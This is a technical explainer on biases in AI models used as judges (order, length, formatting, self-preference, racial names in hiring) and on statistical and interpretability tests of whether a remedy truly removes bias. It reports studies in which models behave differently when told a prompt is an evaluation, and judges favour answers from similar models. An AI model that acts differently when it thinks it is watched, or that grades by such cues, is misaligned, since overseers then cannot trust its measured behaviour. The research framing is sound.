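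Order swaps are harder to use when a judge returns only a choice, as many do. The usual rule keeps the verdict if both orders agree and calls a tie if they don't. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. With a random order, it is right 75% of the time. If its two attempts are independent, it is right in both orders 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time and wrong in both 4% of the time, and the other 42% are ties. The verdicts that remain are right 93% of the time, but they cover only 58% of comparisons.

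This explains why swapping helped on one benchmark and hurt on another in Soumik's tests. On MT-Bench, people called 24% of the comparisons ties, and the judges' agreement with them rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points, although only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant. On LLMBar, one answer is always clearly better, so a tie is always wrong and the rule discarded correct verdicts. Accuracy there fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points, and the drop was statistically significant for three of the five judges.

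A judge can also be sensitive to order without preferring either position overall. Soumik's judges had almost no average preference for either position when the two answers were identical. But Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that MiniMax-M2.7, one of their stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. For a single important decision, swapping the order is useful because it shows which verdicts are unstable. It doesn't correct for bias from length or formatting, since the longer answer is longer in both orders.

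### Correcting for length

A statistical correction leaves individual verdicts alone and adjusts the final ranking. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often the judge would prefer a model if its answers were as long as its rival's. A simple version fits this equation to many comparisons:

log-odds of choosing A = A's advantage in quality + β × (A's extra length)

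The log-odds are log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the judge chooses A. If the judge picks A 64% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.58. If A's extra length accounts for 0.40 of that, subtracting it leaves 0.18, which is a win rate of about 54% for A.

The correction needs a separate β for each judge, because judges can prefer opposite things. Soumik had judges compare answers with padded versions that added words but no new facts. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B strongly favoured padding, scoring +0.44, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12.

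Soumik also cut thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges correctly preferred the full version at least 88% of the time. If a model's longer answers tend to be its more complete ones, the regression may count this preference as length bias and subtract it. People would have to rate some of the answers to tell a justified preference from length bias.

### What averaging and voting do

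Suppose each of the m judges on a panel gives a score equal to the true quality plus a shared bias b and a random error. Each error has variance s², and any two judges' errors have correlation r. The sum of the errors has variance ms² + m(m − 1)rs². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

s²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m

With five judges, s = 1 and r = 0.6, the variance of the average score is (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 0.68. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.2. Adding more judges cannot bring the variance below rs², which here is 0.6. If every judge scores half a point too high, the average is also half a point too high, however many judges there are.

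Voting can make a shared bias worse. Suppose two answers are equally good, and each of five independent judges picks the one with neater formatting 60% of the time. The formatted answer wins if at least three judges pick it, which has probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If each judge independently picks the answer favoured by a shared bias 60% of the time, a majority vote of 101 judges will pick that answer about 98% of the time. If the judges always voted alike, the figure would stay at 60%, so independence makes this bias worse even though it reduces random error. Averaging the judges' scores, or reporting the share of votes instead of the winner, avoids amplifying the bias.

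*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for panels, reporting that panels of smaller, varied models beat single large judges on six datasets. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) points out that the 2024 paper compared the panel with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one.

### How often judges make the same mistakes

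Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The variance formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

m/(1 + (m − 1)r) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, although identifying the best judge requires knowing the correct answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Ambiguous sentences don't fully explain this dependence between judges. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

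Repeated verdicts from one model add even less. Yang and colleagues found error correlations above 0.94 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 model. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The table shows their results on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

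| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The strongest judges make few mistakes, but they tend to make the same ones, even when they come from different companies. Adding weak models raised the effective number of judges, which measures their independence, but made the majority vote less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Even a judge that guessed at random would raise the effective number. On a second dataset, about safety, however, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested.

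Larger surveys of models show the same pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two of the 71 models they studied both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even after accounting for shared developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

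Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés for 30 jobs. They then simulated 20 employers with the same vacancy, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the employers had chosen at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor fit, so the simulation doesn't show that all of them were treated unfairly. But when one model wrongly rejects an applicant, other models may make the same mistake.

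None of these studies shows whether judges make the same mistakes because they all respond to an irrelevant cue, such as a confident tone, or because none of them knows the answer. A low correlation between judges' errors also doesn't prove that the judges are fair. If every judge took exactly half a point off every applicant from one group, their errors within that group could still be uncorrelated.

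### Weighting judges to cancel a bias

Judges that share a bias may differ in how strongly they react to the cue, and this can make the bias removable. Suppose Q is an answer's quality and L its extra length. One judge gives Q + 0.4L and another gives Q + 0.1L. Averaging leaves 0.25L, but another combination removes length completely:

[4(Q + 0.1L) − (Q + 0.4L)]/3 = Q

The large weights also magnify the judges' random errors. If both judges reacted equally to length, no weighted average of their scores could remove its effect.

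In practice nobody knows Q or how strongly each judge reacts. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) estimates both from the correlations among the scores of 11 to 20 small judges, without using correct answers. It looks for a few hidden factors behind the scores, treats one as quality and the others as confounders such as length, and weights the judges to recover quality. On peer reviews, one confounder correlated with the review's length at about 0.49.

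The method had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to majority voting. On the same dataset, its error was about 9% lower than that of simple averaging. Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of a cue by adding a fake citation to answers. This changed averaged scores by 0.325 points and the method's scores by 0.233, a little over a quarter less.

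By default, the version for numerical scores assumes that the strongest factor the judges share is quality. If the answers were all about equally good but varied a lot in formatting, the strongest factor might be formatting, and the method would reward it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is in doubt. On six datasets with yes-or-no or preference labels, this version did worse than majority voting on three, while their other version beat majority voting on all six.

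Zhang and colleagues instead train a small network to pull each judge's ratings towards the panel's consensus. This raised the judges' average correlation with human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. However, the unadjusted consensus had a correlation of 0.89, so averaging the ratings would have worked better for anyone who had them from all ten judges. When the researchers removed the features that compare each answer with the judge's own writing, the judges agreed with one another even more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510. The researchers acknowledge that their method could reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

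Other results are less encouraging about elaborate weighting. In Kohli's tests, the consistently effective methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues found no rule that reliably beat a plain majority vote.

### Which biases a mixed panel can cancel

A mixed panel reduces the effect of any one judge's bias. If one of five judges gives its own answers an extra point, the panel's average rises by only 0.2 points. Leaving out the judge that wrote the answer removes this increase, but other judges may still favour answers from models like themselves. Goel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A panel therefore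 needs judges that make different mistakes, and choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee this.

Averaging scores across a panel also helps cancel biases that run in opposite directions. Soumik's five judges have an average preference for padding of +0.18, because Claude and GPT-4o partly offset the others. But all five prefer formatted text, by an average of +0.53, so a panel of these judges would still strongly favour bullet points.

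Hiring bias looks more like formatting bias than padding bias, because the models lean the same way. When reminded that discrimination is illegal, all four models in Karvonen and Marks's table favoured Black candidates. Sending each application to one of the four at random would therefore leave an average gap of 8.3 points.

Biases like these may come from the similar text and training methods that developers use, but the cause isn't settled. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models 100 extra steps of training on people's preferences, to test whether such training makes judges' errors more alike. The correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, but commercial models go through far more training.

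To cancel a bias that every model shares, a panel needs a member that lacks it or leans the other way. One option is to add simple programs, since formatting doesn't affect a program that checks facts against a list. Zhao and colleagues added eight programs to their panel, and their method's error was then 15.2% lower than majority voting's. Another option is to add people. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the tasks where nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. But people can share biases too, including racial ones, and adding them to a hiring panel could bring back discrimination that the models don't have.

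## How can one test that the bias itself changed?

A gap between groups can close while the judge still reacts to the cue in many individual cases. It can also seem to close because the judge has become more lenient, or because the test was too small to detect it. A good test counts the verdicts that still change with the cue, compares that number with how many change when the same input is run again, and repeats the comparison on cues and prompts that nobody used to develop the remedy. Finding out whether the model also processes the cue differently requires separate experiments on its activations.

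### Gaps, flips and noise

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects 400 applications, each in two versions that differ only in the applicant's name. Before any treatment, the judge gives the two versions different verdicts in 60 pairs. The difference hurts the group under study in 48 of those pairs and helps it in 12.

net gap = (48 − 12)/400 = 9 percentage points

flip rate = (48 + 12)/400 = 15%

After the treatment, 30 verdicts flip each way. The net gap is now zero, but the flip rate is still 15%, so the name changes the verdict in as many cases as before. A treatment that gave everyone in the disadvantaged group a small bonus could have this result. The judge would then accept some applicants it had rejected because of their names, along with others it would have rejected under a different name.

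Some of these flips could be random. Researchers often set a model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most probable next token, but *The Audit Decides the Verdict* notes that this doesn't make its answers fully repeatable. Running identical inputs twice measures the remaining noise. If 4% of the verdicts differ between identical runs, noise would flip about 16 of the 400 pairs, give or take 4, which is too few to explain 60. Researchers need to measure this noise both before and after the treatment, because a treatment that only makes the judge's verdicts less random would also lower the flip rate.

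Comparing pairs of names from the same group helps show whether the judge is reacting to the group or to any change of name, which reruns can't show. Replacing "Emily" with "Claire", for example, might also flip some borderline cases. If same-group swaps flip 14% of verdicts, the judge is sensitive to name changes in general, and the suggested group explains very little. If they flip only 5%, the group probably explains most of the 15% flip rate. Using several names per group also guards against one unusual name driving the result. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* used five for each combination of race and gender, and leaving out any one of them hardly changed its estimates.

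Real judges can have a small net gap and a high flip rate. When Zhou and colleagues added cues to pairs of answers, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 4,504 verdicts went from right to wrong and 291 went from wrong to right. That is a net loss of 2.1 points, but 15% of the verdicts changed. The researchers checked whether the flips were lopsided with McNemar's test, which uses only the two counts, b and c:

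χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

For one of the Skywork reward models, the counts were 288 and 243 out of 3,004, which gives a test statistic of 3.6 and p = 0.056. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the cues had no significant effect, although 17.7% of the verdicts changed. Some of those changes may have come from the editing, since Zhou and colleagues had a model rewrite both answers for many of the cues.

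For numerical scores, Li and colleagues report the flip rate and the mean absolute deviation, which is the average size of the change regardless of its sign. If a label raises one score by 2 points and lowers another by 2, the average change is 0 but the mean absolute deviation is 2.

### Separating the cue from general leniency

A treatment can raise or lower every score, and this can look like a change in the cue effect. A regression separates the two:

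score = a + b·cue + c·quality + d·treatment + e·(cue × treatment)

Here cue is 1 if the answer carries the label and 0 if it doesn't, and treatment is 1 after the remedy and 0 before it. Quality is an independent rating, for example from people who never saw the label. The cue effect is b before the remedy and b + e after it, so e, the change in the cue effect, is the quantity of interest. The change in the scores of unlabelled answers is d.

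Suppose answers average 7.0 without the label "GPT-2" and 6.2 with it. After a fairness instruction, the averages are 7.5 and 7.2. Then b = −0.8, d = 0.5 and e = 0.5. The labelled answers gained one point, but half of that is general leniency, and a penalty of 0.3 remains. Estimating e also avoids the common mistake of concluding that the cue effect changed just because it was significant before the treatment and not significant afterwards.

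In complete counterfactual pairs, both versions have the same quality, so controlling for quality mainly makes the estimate more precise. It matters much more when the groups have different applications, which can happen by accident. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, the schedule happened to pair Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. One rewording of the instructions seemed to leave Black applicants 0.32 points behind White ones, but comparing the same applications under both wordings reduced the effect to −0.01.

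For yes-or-no verdicts, greater leniency can shrink the gap between two groups' acceptance rates even if the judge's preference stays the same. Suppose a judge accepts 50% of one group and 40% of the other. The odds of acceptance are 1 to 1 and 2 to 3, a ratio of 1.5. If a treatment makes the judge accept 90% of the first group and the ratio stays at 1.5, it will accept about 86% of the second. The gap falls from 10 points to about 4, so both the gap in points and the ratio of the odds are worth reporting.

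A cue may also matter only for some applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann let the effect of race differ between bands of credit scores, because an average that includes very weak and very strong applicants could hide a bias against those in the middle.

A low bias score doesn't show that a model's verdicts are good. Some small models reached zero bias by rejecting everyone, so accuracy and acceptance rates must also stay within limits chosen in advance. To make the accuracy measurement fair, the cue should appear equally often on correct and wrong answers. High accuracy without cues doesn't rule out bias either. Two of the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested were right about 83% of the time without added cues, but the cues overturned 23.3% of one model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the other's.

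### How small a gap counts as none?

A non-significant gap doesn't show that a judge is fair. The usual significance test checks whether the data rule out a gap of exactly zero. A small sample can rarely do that, so almost any judge would pass a test with 20 applications.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test requires evidence that the gap is negligible. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, the largest gap they would treat as negligible. The judge passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its gap lies within that margin of zero. A judge whose true gap is as large as the margin then has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

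In the example with 400 pairs, the standard error of the gap after treatment is √(0.15/400), or about 1.9 percentage points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, from −3.2 to +3.2 points. With a margin of 2 points, the judge fails even though its measured gap is zero, because the data are still compatible with a gap of 3 points.

The margin should depend on what would count as harm. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo called back applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 points more often than those with Black-sounding names, the same pattern found in field experiments on employers. A margin of 3 points would let such a model pass, so 2 points is about the largest margin one could defend in hiring.

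If the true gap is zero, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × flip rate / margin²

With a flip rate of 15% and a margin of 2 points, this is 8.57 × 0.15/0.02², or about 3,200 pairs. Halving the margin quadruples the number. If only noise flipped verdicts, at the 4% rate, about 860 pairs would be enough. Each pair has to use a different application, because running the same dozen résumés hundreds of times only shows how the judge treats those résumés.

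*The Audit Decides the Verdict* shows how much sample size can matter. Its models ranked four job applicants at a time, and the researchers wanted to rule out a penalty of 0.067 rank positions for Black applicants, the largest racial gap in ranking that an earlier study had reported. The first 150 sets of applicants could only rule out penalties above 0.174 positions. Adding 600 more sets lowered that limit to 0.052, which was enough to rule out a 0.067 penalty. The researchers disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result, but fixing the sample size in advance would have been better. They didn't collect more data for lending and medical triage, so a penalty of 0.067 positions remains possible there.

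The same study found that Black job applicants had a rating advantage of 0.047 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. Taken alone, this gap is just distinguishable from zero, but it also passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.090. Passing such a test therefore doesn't show that a gap is zero, only that it is smaller than the chosen margin.

Researchers can also check that their test can detect a bias by planting one. When the team added a disparity of 0.50 positions to the triage rankings, the analysis measured 0.48, and when they added 0.25, it measured 0.19. It could not distinguish planted disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. The disputed penalty, 0.067, lies between those two values, so the test could not reliably detect a bias of that size.

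An equivalence test on the net gap would pass a judge with many flips in both directions, because they cancel out. The flip rate therefore needs its own limit. A sensible limit would cap how far the flip rate may exceed the rate for swaps between names from the same group.

### New cues, contexts and formats

A judge can also learn to pass a particular test without losing its bias. Developers who tuned a remedy on names should therefore test it on kinds of cue they held back, such as colleges, hobbies or dialect, and not just on new names, because different cues can lead to different conclusions about bias (*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, 2026). The midpoint edit by Karvonen and Marks passed such a test with colleges, but the outside critic that Yin and colleagues tried often failed on unfamiliar cues.

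The test also needs the prompt that an employer would really use, because details about the company widened the racial gaps in hiring.

The bias a test finds can depend on whether the model is asked to rate or to rank. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, gave 14 models invented requests for financial aid from people whose names suggested different races. When the models rated one request at a time, they favoured minority applicants. When they ranked several side by side, they penalised some of the same groups. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and triage and didn't find it, but its ranking prompts allowed ties, so the earlier result may partly come from forcing models to choose. A remedy that has passed only a rating test still needs a ranking test before anyone uses the judge to rank.

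New formats also change scores for reasons unrelated to the cue. Li and colleagues found that replacing the score labels 1 to 5 with Roman numerals altered between 16% and 52% of scores, depending on the judge and the dataset. The cue's effect should therefore be measured by comparing both versions of an input, such as a labelled and an unlabelled answer, in the same format. Ranking tests should also rotate the order of candidates, because in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, an effect about as large as any demographic one.

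The effect of length should be tested separately, because a fairness instruction at the top of a prompt might have less effect when a thirty-page application file follows it, and an edit estimated on short texts might miss some of what the model computes over long ones. Attaching the same realistic documents to both versions of each application would lengthen the prompts without changing the comparison.

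### Does the judge recognise the test?

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that recognising a test can change measured bias. The researchers asked models for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and said the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that triggered the donation. When the researchers added that the prompt was part of an evaluation, this bias shrank in almost all the models they retested. It nearly vanished in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

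The task was estimation, not judging, and the added sentence may have worked as a warning to be careful. Still, adding such a sentence to a judge's prompt would be a useful check. If the verdicts change, the judge wasn't already treating the original prompt fully as a test. If they don't, either the judge had already recognised the test or recognising it makes no difference.

Earlier evidence suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, made prompts for six open models look more like tests of gender bias. The models then used "they" more often and "he" less often. However, one change was to ask for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word", which alters the task as well as its apparent purpose.

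In FairFund-Bench, the models also divided $10,000 between several people. The racial disparity was $36 when the requests were identical except for the names, and $121 when other details varied too, which disguised the comparison. Lukk takes this as a sign that models adjust when they notice an audit. A simpler explanation is that identical requests deserve identical amounts. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, the models gave tied ranks to every set of candidates who differed only in the race their names suggested, and to every set who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. A tie between otherwise identical applications is therefore weak evidence about racial bias, whether or not the model has recognised the test.

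Asking models whether they recognise a test can mislead. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, models choosing from a list of possible purposes called 70% of the disguised comparisons fairness tests, but also 74% of comparisons with no racial contrast. The list seems to have suggested the answer, because when the models had to describe the purpose in their own words, they called 2% and 5% of these comparisons fairness tests, respectively, compared with 89% of undisguised comparisons of race.

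Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found a similar problem with methods for measuring recognition. A question that detected recognition well in one model could do no better than chance in another.

A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six open models. In every model, the classifiers distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the activations differ, but not that the difference affects the models' behaviour.

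Betley and colleagues also tested a fairness instruction on coding agents that graded answers written by one model but labeled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to answers labeled with the names of more capable models. An instruction to rate fairly removed this bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. The result for Claude Code doesn't show whether the agent stopped relying on the names or behaved more carefully because the instruction suggested that someone was checking.

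To disguise the comparison, researchers can take real inputs, change one cue and submit the two versions in separate sessions. When the models in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* saw a single application, they never described it in their own words as a fairness test. Researchers can then apply the same treatment to disguised and undisguised inputs. If e is large only when the comparison is obvious, the treatment may not help in real use.

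### Tracing the route inside the model

Internal bias scores can be measured without applications or essays, but they may not show how biased a model is in use. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made some word embeddings more biased and others less so, and measured the bias by how close male and female words lay to words about, for example, careers and families. They then used the embeddings in two tasks, detecting hate speech and working out whom a pronoun refers to. The internal score correlated fairly well with bias in the task in a handful of conditions, but in most there was no correlation or a negative one.

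Part of the problem was that the two measures used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the applications. It found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but little or none for hate speech. Even when the embeddings had an internal score of zero, the pronoun system's performance still differed clearly between stereotypical and non-stereotypical cases. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about associations and decisions.

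Mediation analysis connects a model's internals to its scores more directly. Let x₀ be an answer without the label and x₁ the same answer with it. Let m₀ and m₁ be the values of some part of the model when it reads x₀ and x₁, and let S(x, m) be the score the model gives x when researchers hold that part at m.

total effect = S(x₁, m₁) − S(x₀, m₀)

indirect effect = S(x₀, m₁) − S(x₀, m₀)

direct effect = S(x₁, m₀) − S(x₀, m₀)

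To estimate the indirect effect, one records m₁ while the model reads the labelled answer, then runs the model on the unlabelled answer with m₁ in place of m₀. Suppose the answer scores 7.0 without the label and 6.2 with it, and the swap lowers the unlabelled answer's score to 6.4. The indirect effect is then −0.6, out of a total effect of −0.8. If holding the part at m₀ while the model reads the labelled answer gives 6.8, the direct effect is −0.2. The two effects add up to the total here, but they may not in a model whose parts interact.

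*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach to language models. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The researchers left "nurse" in the sentence but gave single neurons or attention heads the values they would have had for "man". Much of the effect came from relatively few components, and the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect.

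Newer work applies the same idea more widely. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) estimates the effects at every layer to guide its edits. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) changes several components at once, which helps when no single component accounts for the bias.

A swap uses values from real inputs, so it is better suited than steering to finding which parts of the model a written cue normally acts through, a question Xu and colleagues left open. But the swapped part has to be small. If researchers replace a whole layer at every token, all later computation depends on the replacement, so the indirect effect equals the total effect by construction. Swapping a single direction or attention head is more informative, especially when compared with swapping a random one.

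A treatment can bring the total effect to zero without removing the bias. For example, an indirect effect of −0.6 and a direct effect of +0.6 would mean that the old route still works and something else offsets it. If both effects are zero, one can put the label's pre-treatment activations into the treated model. If they still lower the score, the later part of the route is intact, and another prompt might bring the bias back. That would be evidence of suppression, as with the mortgage decisions, which were equal but hid internal differences that could reverse them. If the activations no longer lower the score under many different prompts, the case for removal is stronger, at least for this route. An instruction leaves the weights unchanged, so the old activations should mostly still fit. Fine-tuning may change how the model represents the label, which makes a swap that has no effect harder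 to interpret.

The intermediate variable can also be the judge's written reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared hiring decisions on eight résumés under names suggesting a Black woman or a White man. It grouped the sentences in the model's reasoning into 16 types, such as those calling the candidate overqualified. On average, the presence of these sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions, and the mediation was significant for five of the eight résumés. However, the estimate comes from a regression, so a hidden leaning towards rejection could have produced both the sentences and the decision. The meta-analysis that found no mediation in people also had to rely on correlations to link the intermediate variable to the outcome. With a model, researchers can insert or delete a sentence in the reasoning and see whether the decision changes.

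### Which evidence supports which claim

Users of closed models, who can't swap activations, can usually test only the first three claims in the table.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it still leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The measure moved | A change in the bias score that exceeds the variation between identical runs | Whether any real verdict changed |
| Verdicts moved | Counterfactual pairs from the actual task, with a net gap inside a preset margin, a flip rate close to that of same-group swaps, an estimate of e, and stable accuracy and acceptance rates | Whether the result holds for other cues and prompts |
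| The effect transfers | The same results on held-back cues, realistic prompts, new formats and longer inputs, including inputs that the judge doesn't recognise as tests | Whether the judge ignores the cue or compensates for it |
| The pathway changed | Total, direct and indirect effects before and after treatment, with random swaps for comparison | Whether the cue can take a route that nobody examined |
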